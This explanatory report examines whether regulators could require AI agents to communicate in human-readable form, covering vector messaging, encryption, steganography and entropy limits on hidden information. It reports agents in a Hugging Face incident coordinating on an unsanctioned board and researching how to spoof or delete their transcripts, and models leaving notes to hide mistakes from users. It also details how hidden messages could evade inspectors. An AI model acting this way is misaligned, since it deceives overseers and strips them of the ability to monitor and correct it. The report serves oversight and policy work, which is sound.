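# Could regulators enforce a requirement that AI agents communicate only in human-legible form?

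## What the requirement would say and who wants it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. Companies increasingly assign several agents to one job. One plans the work, others search, write code or check results, and they have to share what they find. A legibility requirement would make whoever runs such a system keep the messages between agents in a form that people can read and understand. The idea drew wide press attention on 8 December 2026, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were talking to one another in "neuralese". *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) describes neuralese as a mathematical language that models can use to reason and communicate without text.

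### Sender, receiver and inspector

Language models take in text and put out text, so the easiest way to connect two agents is to feed one's output to the other as input. Developers also have agents exchange structured data, which consists of named fields with values (an order number, a date, a status of "done" or "failed") that ordinary software can check without interpreting language. Agents also leave files for one another and share memory, a store of notes that several agents write to and later read from. One system often combines these methods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

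A rule that covered only messages between separate agents would miss notes that a model saves in memory for itself to read later. Scribner reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some AI models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users.

People mostly read this traffic to find out which agent introduced an error or why a job stalled. The safety reason for reading it is that a plan written in words gives people a chance to object before the agents carry it out. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls that chance an accidental benefit of the way current models reason. Writing down intermediate steps in ordinary language let models think for longer, and it also left text that people, and weaker models they trust more, could read. Without that text, Linch argues in a line that Scribner quotes, overseers can monitor only behaviour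 and not intent. Linch was writing about a single model's reasoning, but the argument also applies to messages between agents, because a group of agents has to put its plans into some shared form before it can act on them together.

A model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and turns them into text for people to read. Agents could skip the text and send each other the vectors directly, and experimenters have already measured large speed gains from this.

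Enforcement can be modeled with three parties. One agent, the sender, has a message for another agent, the receiver. An inspector between them (called a "warden" in the technical literature) reads the message and may pass it on, change it or block it. The inspector can be an employee, a program or another AI model, and need not work for the government. A regulator could read messages itself, or it could order companies to inspect their own agents and then check that they do. The inspector's job is hard because the sender and receiver may share things the inspector lacks, such as an encryption key, an agreed code, the same underlying model or a long history of working together.

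The arrangement also assumes that every message passes through the inspector. That assumption had already failed on the Hugging Face message board. Baronchelli, citing Microsoft's account, reports that agents in the same incident researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. If a sender can rewrite its transcript, an inspector can't rely on it to show what was sent, even if it is in plain English.

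### Four kinds of illegible message

Suppose an agent that buys parts has to tell an agent that schedules a factory, "The supplier has confirmed delivery on Thursday." An inspector could fail to learn what passed between them in four ways, and each calls for a different check.

Instead of the sentence, the buying agent might send a vector message, a long list of numbers copied from inside the model. The inspector can see that the numbers are not words without understanding them, so the check is mainly about what kind of data the software lets through. But a sender can also write the numbers as letters and digits in a text field, so the inspector also has to check whether the characters form language, which is slightly harder than checking the data format.

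Encryption is different because the words still exist. The sender writes a sentence and scrambles it with a key, so the inspector sees what looks like random characters, but anyone with the key can recover the original. The check is whether the inspector has the key or sees the message before the sender encrypts it. A sensible rule would target messages the inspector has no way to read, rather than ban all encryption, since companies encrypt ordinary traffic to protect it from thieves.

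The sender might instead hide a message inside good plain English, a practice known as steganography. Suppose the two agents have agreed that "has confirmed delivery on Thursday" means go ahead with some other plan, and "has confirmed Thursday delivery" means wait. Both statements are true, and a careful employee might have written either, so an inspector can't detect the hidden message by reading closely. The inspector has to look for statistical traces across many messages, rewrite each message so that the original choice of wording is lost, or obtain the sender's model and test whether it would have produced those words.

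Agents can also give ordinary words a private meaning, so that a reader misses the point even though nobody is hiding anything. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) relays a Guardian story about simulated towns run by Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, where agents began using the phrase "The ledger remembers" to warn that the town records conduct and will consult the record. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that being able to observe agents is not the same as being able to understand them. To learn what such a phrase means, an inspector has to follow it through many uses and compare it with what the agents then do, as Baronchelli recommends. Baronchelli also points out that the problem arises even when agents are candid. This distinguishes it from steganography, in which the sender intends to mislead the inspector.

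These failures can overlap, and a message that passes one check may still fail another. A format check that caught every vector message would still allow both Thursday sentences. "Human-legible" therefore covers several conditions, and a legislature could adopt some of them without the rest.

### What Microsoft has proposed

The most direct statement of the rule comes from Microsoft, which published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation on 14 September 2026. The draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), and it covers the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Scribner reports that it prohibits those models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems.

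The prohibition applies to reasoning as well as communication, so it should also cover a note that a model leaves for itself in neuralese. But any inspector would answer to Microsoft, and the code doesn't apply to models that other companies build. When an MAI agent deals with an outside agent, only the MAI agent has to follow the rule.

The scope of the prohibition depends on the word "neuralese", which has had several meanings. Baronchelli traces it to a 2017 paper by Andreas and coauthors, who tentatively used it to name the vectors that neural agents had learned to pass to each other. A 2025 research agenda on monitoring AI reasoning distinguishes neuralese from "encoded reasoning", which includes steganography and the gradual drift of a model's language away from ordinary usage. Microsoft, on Baronchelli's account, uses the word for AI reasoning or communication that is "hidden from,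 or unintelligible to, humans". Under the 2017 meaning, the code would forbid only vector messages. Under Microsoft's meaning, it would plausibly forbid encrypted and hidden messages too. Phrases with private meanings are a doubtful case. Baronchelli thinks "neuralese" does not usually cover them, but a phrase that outsiders cannot interpret is fairly plainly unintelligible. A regulator who borrowed the term without defining it would leave the scope of the rule uncertain, and a company accused of a breach would use that uncertainty in its defense.

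The second document is Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the white paper that accompanied Smith's warning on 8 December. According to Baronchelli's summary, Microsoft argues that advanced agents should be given more autonomy in research and development only if they can be monitored. It supports this with a line from its draft code: "[I]f humans can’t understand it, humans can’t oversee it."

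A condition of this sort shifts the burden of proof from the enforcer to the developer. To enforce a prohibition, the enforcer has to find an illegible message and prove that it is one. With a condition, the developer has to show that it can monitor its agents before it gives them more freedom. That shift could matter a great deal for hidden messages and private meanings, which are hard to prove in any single case. The condition also applies to only one kind of work, so two agents negotiating the price of freight would be outside it, whatever they sent each other.

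Microsoft doesn't treat readable text as enough either. It notes that a model can say one thing and do another, so it also asks for independent evidence of what agents do. In the executive summary, Microsoft proposes that every agent should have a distinct identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits, monitor consequential activity and preserve records that others can verify, and high-consequence systems would have an external brake that can pause or terminate them. These measures would help an inspector identify which agent sent a message and whom to contact about it. But they don't determine what form the message takes, so a company could log a vector message and attribute it to a named owner without knowing what it meant.

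### What Microsoft asks of the law

Some coverage went further than the documents. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026) ended by claiming that the company wants a ban, and the subheading said Microsoft was pressing legislators to limit AI that reasons and communicates in numbers without proper human supervision.

The list of what Microsoft wants from Congress reads otherwise. As Giella sets it out in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (2026), it has five items:

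- legal limits on the development and use of the most dangerous AI capabilities;
- safety regulation for advanced frontier models, including evaluations by government;
- measures against misuse, including a duty on cloud providers to know which customers are accessing AI models;
- preparation for AI incidents and the capacity to respond to them;
- closer international collaboration.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, Smith named two uses of AI that should be off limits to private companies. One is AI built to break encryption. The other is autonomous recursive self-improvement with no cap on computing power, in which AI systems produce more and more capable successors without real human oversight. Neither restriction would govern how agents communicate, and because the first concerns AI that attacks other people's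 encryption, agents could still encrypt their own messages.

Still, the headline has some basis. The white paper makes monitoring a condition of autonomy in its chapter on legal limits, so Microsoft may well intend legislators to adopt that condition. If they did, a laboratory whose research agents communicated in vectors would probably fail to meet it, at least until someone builds good tools for reading vectors. That would fall well short of a ban, since it would restrict neuralese in only one sensitive kind of work.

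Constantin reports that Microsoft wants government testing to apply only at what it calls the "true frontier", and wants to exempt open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, so that smaller developers do not face rules they cannot meet. If Congress adopted that exemption and attached a monitoring condition to the same tests, agents built on open-weight models would escape it. Those are also the models that outsiders can most easily modify to send vectors, because they have access to the whole model.

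### How much of this is happening

*Microsoft Warns AI Agents Are Talking in 'Neuralese' Humans Can't Read* (Faisal, 2026) paraphrases Smith as saying that agents have begun to seek one another out, coordinate when an opportunity arises and talk in neuralese. Scribner points out that Smith did not specify which agents do this or how widespread it is, and adds that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments. Smith also wrote that laboratories are developing models that increasingly reason internally instead of spelling out their steps. This second claim is about reasoning inside a single model, so it is not evidence that agents in use are sending vectors to each other. It does lend some support to the worry about messages, since a developer who is comfortable with unreadable reasoning may not insist on readable messages.

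The Hugging Face incident, which Microsoft lists among its examples, involved a different problem. According to Baronchelli, the agents there coined names. One used RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and another then built a system with that name to log resets of their environment. Others used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions involving shared infrastructure. A ban on vector messages would not have covered these labels, because they were words typed as text. The problem was that the agents had a channel nobody had approved, and an outsider would have needed time to work out what their labels did.

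The AI Futures Project shares Microsoft's worry about neuralese. In its speculative scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the arrival of neuralese marks the point at which people can no longer oversee AI, as Scribner notes. But on the public evidence, a rule against vector messages would be mostly preventive in late 2026. There is a reasonable case for acting early, because few companies would have to rebuild anything. If a regulator waited until whole industries ran on vectors, it would be asking them to accept slower and perhaps worse agents. But the rule would also give up real gains in speed to prevent a harm that nobody has yet documented outside the laboratory.

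Competition complicates a voluntary approach. According to Faisal, Smith argued that even safety-minded laboratories keep rushing forward because they fear losing ground to rivals. If that is right, a company that forbids its own models a faster way of communicating puts itself at a disadvantage, and it is most likely to abandon the rule when vectors become worth using. A law would hold its rivals to the same rule. This is probably the best argument for turning something like Microsoft's code into legislation, and it is a little odd that Microsoft has not clearly asked for that.

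It is unclear whether any current law or pending bill contains such a rule. Scribner, Baronchelli and Faisal all wrote about neuralese and oversight in December 2026, and none of them cites a statute or bill that prescribes the form of agents' messages. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because none of them set out to survey legislation, and the duty could be part of a broader clause on monitoring or human oversight. Microsoft wants Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027, but none of the five items on its list explicitly requires legibility. The written prohibition that does exist is in Microsoft's draft code and has no legal force.

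## Messages made of numbers instead of words

Of the four kinds of illegible message, vector messages are the kind an inspector is most likely to find, because agents can exchange them only with special software and access to a model's internals.

### What one model passes to another

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it based on the tokens that came before. A layer's output is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each layer also stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token.

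When the buying agent writes "The supplier has confirmed delivery on Thursday," the scheduling agent gets only the words and has to compute its own hidden states and KV cache from them. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods that avoid some of this work by sending embeddings, hidden states or the KV cache directly. Sending the cache transfers the most, since the receiver can continue as though it had read everything the sender read.

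Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system of this kind, LatentMAS. A message in it goes through five steps:

1. The sender reads the question and its own instructions and computes a hidden state for the last token.
2. Instead of picking a word, it multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, which makes it resemble an ordinary embedding, and takes the result as its next input. It repeats this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the resulting hidden states "latent thoughts".
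3. The software copies the keys and values from every layer, for both the text the sender read and its latent thoughts.
4. It puts them in front of the receiver's own cache, layer by layer, and the receiver carries on from there.
5. Only the last agent in the team writes any text.

None of this requires training, because the software computes the matrix from weights the model already has.

Suppose the supplier's email was vague, and the buying agent's model gave "Thursday" a probability of 60% and "Friday" 30%, but the agent wrote only "Thursday". According to Liu, the message loses the alternatives, their relative probabilities, the model's uncertainty and the weight it gave to different parts of its context. The agent could have written "probably Thursday, possibly Friday", which would have given the scheduling agent most of what it needed. A longer message can therefore preserve more of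 this information.

### How much a vector can hold

The case for vectors usually starts with their size. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. By this measure, a vector holds nearly 4,000 times as much as a token.

The ratio greatly overstates what a receiver can use, because many of those bits record differences that are usually too small to change what a model does next. Zou and colleagues make a lower estimate by assuming that a hidden state combines as many independent features as it has numbers, and that each feature is present, absent or reversed. Each feature then carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so a vector of 4,096 numbers would hold roughly 6,500 bits, a tenth of its raw size. For the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, they calculate that this is still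 377 times as much information as a token carries. But the estimate depends on a hypothesis about how models represent meaning, and nobody has measured the figure.

The sender also computes its vectors from what it has read. In Qwen3-8B, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so the cache for a 500-token email is more than 70 megabytes. Everything it contains about the supplier comes from the email or the model's weights.

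In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) measured how much information reaches the receiver by giving the sender facts that the receiver could not have known. For each question, they invented four pairs of nonsense words and showed them only to the sender. The receiver then had to choose which of four words was paired with a given word, so guessing would score about 25%. With the cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read irrelevant pairs instead, the score fell to between 23% and 25%.

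They ran the same test on two other systems. KVComm sends the cache from only some layers (11 of 36 in this test), and its receiver scored between 31% and 33%. C2C uses a trained converter to pass a cache from one model to another. Its receiver scored about 23%, no better than when it got the cache for the wrong question. So a system can send many numbers without conveying the facts that matter. Much of a cache may also be redundant. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10–20% of the cache's positions, and Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, note that compressed caches have matched or beaten full ones on several benchmarks.

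### What a ban would cost

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), medical licensing questions (MedQA), school science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and programming (MBPP-Plus and HumanEval-Plus). They used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared LatentMAS with a single model working alone and with teams whose members wrote to each other in text. In a sequential team, a planner, critic, refiner and solver worked one after another. In a hierarchical team, specialists in mathematics, science and code reported to a summarizer.

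| Average result for LatentMAS | Sequential team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain over a single model | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy gain over the text team | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Speed relative to the text team | 4 times | 4.3 times |
| Reduction in tokens relative to the text team | 70.8% | 83.7% |

Scribner repeats the 14.6% figure next to the comparison with text-based agents, but it measures the gain over a model working alone. Replacing text with vectors added far less, and on some tests it lowered the score slightly. On GSM8K, for example, a sequential team of Qwen3-4B agents scored 89.8% with text and 88.2% with vectors.

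The speed gain is larger, but it also depends on what the vector team is compared with. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a single Qwen3-8B took 421 seconds and scored 50.0%. The sequential text team took 2,808 seconds and scored 53.3%, and the vector team took 688 seconds and scored 56.7%. The vector team's lead over the text team equals one problem. A company that could not use vectors might reasonably go back to a single agent, which was faster than either team and somewhat less accurate.

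It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from communication. Cheng and colleagues gave receivers in LatentMAS the cache for a different question. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either the right cache or the wrong one. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the right cache always improved accuracy over the wrong one by less than 2.8 points, the gain over text that they took from Zou and colleagues' reported results. On MedQA, blanking the cache lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points, while swapping in the wrong one lowered it by 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a well-formed cache, but it made little difference which question the cache came from.

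Zhang and Emu got more mixed results. On a set of harder mathematics problems, receiving a message raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points, but a message about a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points. On GSM8K, the same model scored one point lower with messages than without them.

An agent that can solve a problem alone has little to learn from another agent, so these benchmarks may understate the value of vectors to agents that hold different information. But in the nonsense-word test, Qwen3-8B also answered every question when the facts were in its prompt as text. Cheng and colleagues included that condition as a check, not to compare text with vectors, but the result means the test gives no example of a vector conveying something words could not. On present evidence, a ban would mostly slow agents down. However, neither audit tested the claim about speed, and all these experiments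 used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, where the gains could be quite different.

### What products already do

Companies move caches around, mainly to save computation. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a project of the University of Chicago and Microsoft, lets one model reuse the cache that another built from the same text. The two models must share an architecture. The first version cut the wait before the first word of an answer by a factor of up to 2.78, and a later version cut it by a factor of about 3.1. Reusing the whole cache badly damaged accuracy, so DroidSpeak recomputed the layers that mattered most, about 11% of all layers on average, and reused the rest. Its developers say it has been tested in enterprise settings.

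Sharing a cache between copies of the same model is even more common. Liu and colleagues describe it as one of the most important features of the systems that companies use to run models on many machines, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo and ByteDance's AIBrix. In all these cases, the cache is computed from ordinary text that a person can read. Latent thoughts have no such text, and the public evidence for agents exchanging them still comes from experiments.

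### What an inspector would look for

A customer who reaches a model through a service that returns only text can't extract the model's hidden states or insert those of another model. Liu notes that vector methods need access to the internals of both models, which became routine only when developers released open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen. The likely offenders are therefore companies that build or host models and anyone who runs open-weight models on their own machines. The last group could be large, and a regulator might not know who is in it.

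Someone also has to write the code that connects the agents, and an inspector could look for it. LatentMAS passes its caches through an input named "past_key_values" in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Ordinary text generation uses the same input, so the inspector would need to find code that fills it with another agent's output. Configuration files would show which models the agents run and whether they share a store of caches.

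Inspectors can narrow the search further by checking which agents run compatible models, though this helps less than it once did. The experiments in *Agent Primitives* (2026) used only agents running the same model, and Cheng and colleagues found that a small Llama model could not use LatentMAS's messages even from a copy of itself. But Lee, Song and colleagues trained converters between Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026). The receivers kept 95% of the accuracy they had when they read the text themselves. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that agents from different developers can't exchange vectors. An inspector could still look for the converters, which are trained files.

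Traffic volume can also suggest that agents are exchanging caches instead of text. A thousand tokens of English take up about 4 kilobytes as text and about 147 megabytes as a Qwen3-8B cache. Even a method that kept a tenth of the positions would send around 15 megabytes. Single hidden states are much harder to spot by size, at about 8 kilobytes each, and two agents on one machine can share memory without sending anything over a network. In those cases the inspector has to see the code or the running system, which depends on what audit powers the law provides. But none of these checks requires anyone to work out what a message means, so this is the easiest part of the requirement to enforce.

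### Caches, search, pictures and programs

A statute that banned all exchange of vectors would prohibit much harmless software, including cache reuse. Zou and colleagues prove that a model gives the same output whether it loads its own cache or rereads the material the cache was computed from. If that material is recorded text, the cache contains nothing that a person couldn't learn by reading the text. The law could exempt any cache that the operator can rebuild from recorded text. This exemption would cover DroidSpeak but not LatentMAS, whose latent thoughts were never text.

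Search is an easier case. Many agents find documents by turning a query into an embedding and looking for documents with similar embeddings. The embeddings serve as an index, and the agent reads the text of the documents it finds. Liu excludes such databases from the survey on similar grounds, because they hold only text or embeddings from outside the model. An exemption for search should depend on what enters the receiving model, because an agent could also load vectors from the same database directly into its own computation.

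Pictures need a similar condition. People can read a chart or photograph, even though a model turns it into vectors before using it. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions a method that sends latent messages through a model's visual input, which lets different kinds of agents communicate. Such a message need not correspond to any picture. The statute could allow image files that a person can open and view, and forbid agents to send vectors directly to the part of a model that handles images.

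Compiled code is also a list of numbers that few people can read. But programmers produce it from source code, which they can read, and agents that write software have good reasons to send each other finished programs. A sensible rule would probably require the source code as well, and build instructions that let an inspector confirm that the two match. Where the source is unavailable, as with much commercial software, the agents could name the product and version instead of treating the program as a message.

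### Where one agent ends and another begins

All of this assumes that there are two agents. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) cites an earlier observation that one can describe agents exchanging vectors as a single network whose weights fall into blocks. The description is mathematically sound, and a company's lawyers could use it to argue that a planner and a critic are parts of one system. The vectors between them would then be internal computation, like the vectors that every language model passes internally.

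Defining each machine as a separate agent would not work, because operators split large models across several processors that exchange vectors for every token. Defining each model as a separate agent would not work either, since LatentMAS's agents can all be the same model with different instructions. A statute could cover LatentMAS by treating each set of instructions as a separate agent, but a developer could respond by merging the agents. Liu describes work that trains a debate among several agents into a single model, which leaves no messages to inspect.

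Permissions look like a better basis for deciding what counts as a separate agent. If one component can place orders and another can change the factory schedule, the law could treat them as two agents whatever model they run on. This fits the rule's purpose, which is to let people object before agents act together. Microsoft's proposal to give every agent its own identity and permissions would supply the records. A company could still register the whole team as one agent with all the permissions combined, but it would then have one component that can do everything, which limits on permissions are meant to prevent.

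The alternative is a rule that doesn't depend on where an agent ends. Under the test for caches, the operator must be able to rebuild from recorded text everything a model carries from one step to the next. The test applies to both messages and a model's private reasoning, so a company would gain nothing by merging two agents. But it would also make the law much broader, because it would forbid a model to reason in latent thoughts even when it communicates with nobody. Microsoft's draft code applies a rule this broad to the company's own models, but a legislature that meant to regulate only communication might not want to go that far.

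### Translating vectors into words

A company might offer to keep its vectors and supply a translation. Andreas and colleagues tried this with small agents that had learned to exchange vectors in games. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. There were no bilingual texts to learn from, so the translator estimated the situations in which an agent would send a given vector, then looked for the human phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about the sender's situation. They also proved that if the beliefs produced by the vector and the phrase differ on average by at most D, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and rewards run from 0 to 1, then an ideal listener's expected reward falls by at most √(2D) when it works from the translation.

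An example from Andreas and colleagues shows why a useful translation can be false. Suppose one language has a word for "hexagon" and another can only say that a shape has few sides or many. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but in the example only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. A translator built to maximize performance would produce "few". The researchers chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents. A company that tuned its translator on how well its agents did their jobs could unintentionally give inspectors false statements.

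Current methods can translate the internal vectors of large language models into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. One describes a vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In an auditing test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, have released trained versions for popular open models, so an inspector could try them on the models most likely to exchange vectors. LatentMAS also has a "debug mode" that turns its latent thoughts into text.

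These tools would help an investigation, but a translation filed alongside a vector shouldn't count as compliance, because the receiver acts on the vector and the translation may leave out the part that mattered. Translating a vector also means generating text, so translating every message as agents send it would probably use up much of the time that vectors save. An operator could store the vectors and translate a sample later, but then nobody could object before the agents acted.

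A stricter arrangement could qualify, in which the software turns the sender's vector into a description, discards the original, and gives the receiver only the vector rebuilt from that description. Everything the receiver learned would then have passed through words, and a regulator could treat those words as the message. The company would lose most of the speed gained by sending vectors, and in many cases it might as well have its agents write to each other. The words would also need checking, because the two modules train together and are rewarded for reconstructing the vector. They could in principle settle on phrasing that carries information the second module can use but a human reader would miss.

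## How much hidden information fluent text can carry

A sender can usually report the same fact in several ways, and a receiver who knows what to look for can learn something from the sender's choice. The buying agent's choice between two sentences about Thursday is the smallest case, since it answers a single yes-or-no question. A page of ordinary prose contains many such choices. Current language models can use them to hide information while keeping a text's surface meaning, as Shportko notes in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026).

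An inspector who can't find a hidden message can still calculate how long it could be. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how much free choice a sender has.

### Entropy in a two-sentence example

If a sender's possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

Suppose an honest buying agent would write each Thursday sentence half the time. Then H is 1 bit. If it would write one of them 90% of the time, H = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. At 99%, H falls to 0.08 bits, and if the agent always writes the same one, H is zero.

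In the 90% case, the sender could convey a full bit per message by using the two sentences equally often. But the rarer sentence would then appear in half of the messages instead of a tenth, and an inspector who kept count would notice. To keep to the usual proportions, the sender must convey less than half a bit per message on average.

The same formula, applied to a language model's probabilities for the next token, gives the entropy of each token it writes. The entropy of the whole message is the sum of each token's average entropy, given the tokens before it. This sum includes larger choices, such as which point to make next, because they appear as uncertainty about the first word of the next sentence.

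### Why entropy is a ceiling on capacity

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker might smuggle a model's weights out of a data center by hiding them in the model's ordinary answers. They derived a limit from Claude Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem. According to the theorem, no code can represent the output of a random process in fewer bits, on average, than its entropy, and some code always comes within one bit of that minimum.

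Suppose a sender could reliably hide a random 200-bit string in messages with only 150 bits of entropy. The sender could then compress each message to about 150 bits, and the receiver could decompress it and read out all 200. Together they would have encoded 200 random bits in about 150, which the theorem rules out. The argument doesn't depend on how the sender hides the string, so it also covers methods not yet invented. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) had already proved bounds of this kind for communication channels in general.

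The entropy of the sender's text limits how much information it can carry. A sender that doesn't mind looking strange can string random tokens together and convey up to 16.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000. The limit is more useful to an inspector when the sender has to pass as ordinary, because a sender whose messages must follow exactly the same probabilities as innocent ones can hide no more than the entropy of innocent messages.

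A truthful agent cannot use all of that entropy to hide information, because some of it comes from the inspector's uncertainty about the facts. An inspector may not know whether the supplier will deliver on Thursday or Friday, but the agent must report the correct day. It can hide information only in the choices that remain once the facts are fixed. *Steganographic Codes*, a theoretical paper, similarly defines capacity as the largest conditional entropy available within a permitted amount of change to the original. An agent that lies about the day can hide somewhat more, but the inspector can catch the lie by reading the supplier's email.

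How close a sender can get to the ceiling depends on its access to the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that existing methods for language models come close if nobody alters the text on the way. Those methods need the model's probabilities. In *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) studied a sender that knows only the entropy of its channel and can draw samples from it, much as a customer can ask a chatbot for one draft after another. They proved that the number of samples the sender needs grows exponentially with the rate at which it hides bits. A customer could therefore hide only a little in each message, far less than a company that runs its own model could.

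Entropy is also an average, so a sender can't count on fitting a string of that length into any one message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues restate an older result that guarantees nearly as many bits as the min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely message. For the buying agent that writes the same sentence 90% of the time, the min-entropy is 0.15 bits, a third of the ordinary entropy.

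### A worked example

If an agent has 0.5 bits of free choice per token and sends 300-token messages (both figures are assumed, to keep the arithmetic easy), each message can hold at most 300 × 0.5 = 150 bits. That is enough for a 128-bit encryption key. A million such messages can hold at most 150 million bits, or about 19 megabytes.

Whether this is enough depends on the size of the secret. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so an agent would need more than 850 million of these messages to smuggle it out. But a key, a password, or an instruction to wait until Friday fits in one message. The ceiling therefore protects large secrets much better than small ones, and most secrets that would help two agents coordinate are small.

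A few bits can help a receiver that already has most of the information it needs, though less dependably than the headline results of one text-compression experiment suggest. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small Claude model, Haiku, draft an answer to a problem and ask ten yes-or-no questions about it. A larger model, Opus, which had the correct solution, answered the questions, and Haiku revised its draft. On school mathematics problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, Haiku fixed 23.3% with Opus's answers. It still fixed 19.1% when it answered its own questions, so only about four points came from the ten bits. The bits added about nine points on geometry, but on competition mathematics Haiku did worse with them than without them.

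### What current models leave free

Measured entropy in language models' text falls on both sides of the assumed 0.5 bits per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, report a "branching factor", the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token. On science and mathematics exam questions, four Llama-based models, two tuned to follow instructions and two to reason at length, had branching factors of 1.23 to 1.31, or about 0.30 to 0.39 bits per token. In story writing, which allows more choice, a tuned model had a factor of 2.17, or about 1.12 bits.

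A compression experiment gives an upper bound on how much text from a more capable model can hide. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed Opus's answers to competition mathematics problems, using a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to predict each token. The answers shrank to 7.3% of their full size, or roughly 1.1 bits per token if the vocabulary has about 32,000 entries. The true figure is lower, because Mistral can't predict Opus's text as well as Opus can. The difference can be large. When the researchers adapted Mistral to the topic of a set of chatbot conversations, the compressed size of those conversations halved. An inspector with a poor model of the sender will therefore overestimate how much the sender can hide.

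Human writing is less predictable than model output, so it has more room for hidden information. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) puts the entropy of English text at 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits.

| Text | Free choice per token | Most a 300-token message can hold | Most a million messages can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 0.5 bits | 150 bits | 19 MB |
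| Exam answers, tuned Llama-based models (Yang and colleagues) | 0.30–0.39 bits | 90–117 bits | 11–15 MB |
| Stories, a tuned model (Yang and colleagues) | 1.1 bits | about 335 bits | 42 MB |
| Competition mathematics, Opus (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues) | under 1.1 bits | under 330 bits | under 41 MB |
| Human English (*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*) | up to 3.7 bits | about 1,100 bits | about 140 MB |

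The rows are only roughly comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently and the researchers used different settings. Yang and colleagues sampled the exam answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and the stories at 1.0. All the models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. But the practical result would hold even if the figures were fairly far off. At the exam figures, a sender would need two messages instead of one to send a 128-bit key.

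Model-written text can hide less information than human text, partly because developers train models to answer consistently. Yang and colleagues found that this training cuts the branching factor two- to fivefold, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer (from 3.6 bits to 0.3). The branching factor also tends to shrink as a text goes on. Consistent with this, *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that model-written text becomes easier to compress as it gets longer, while human text does not.

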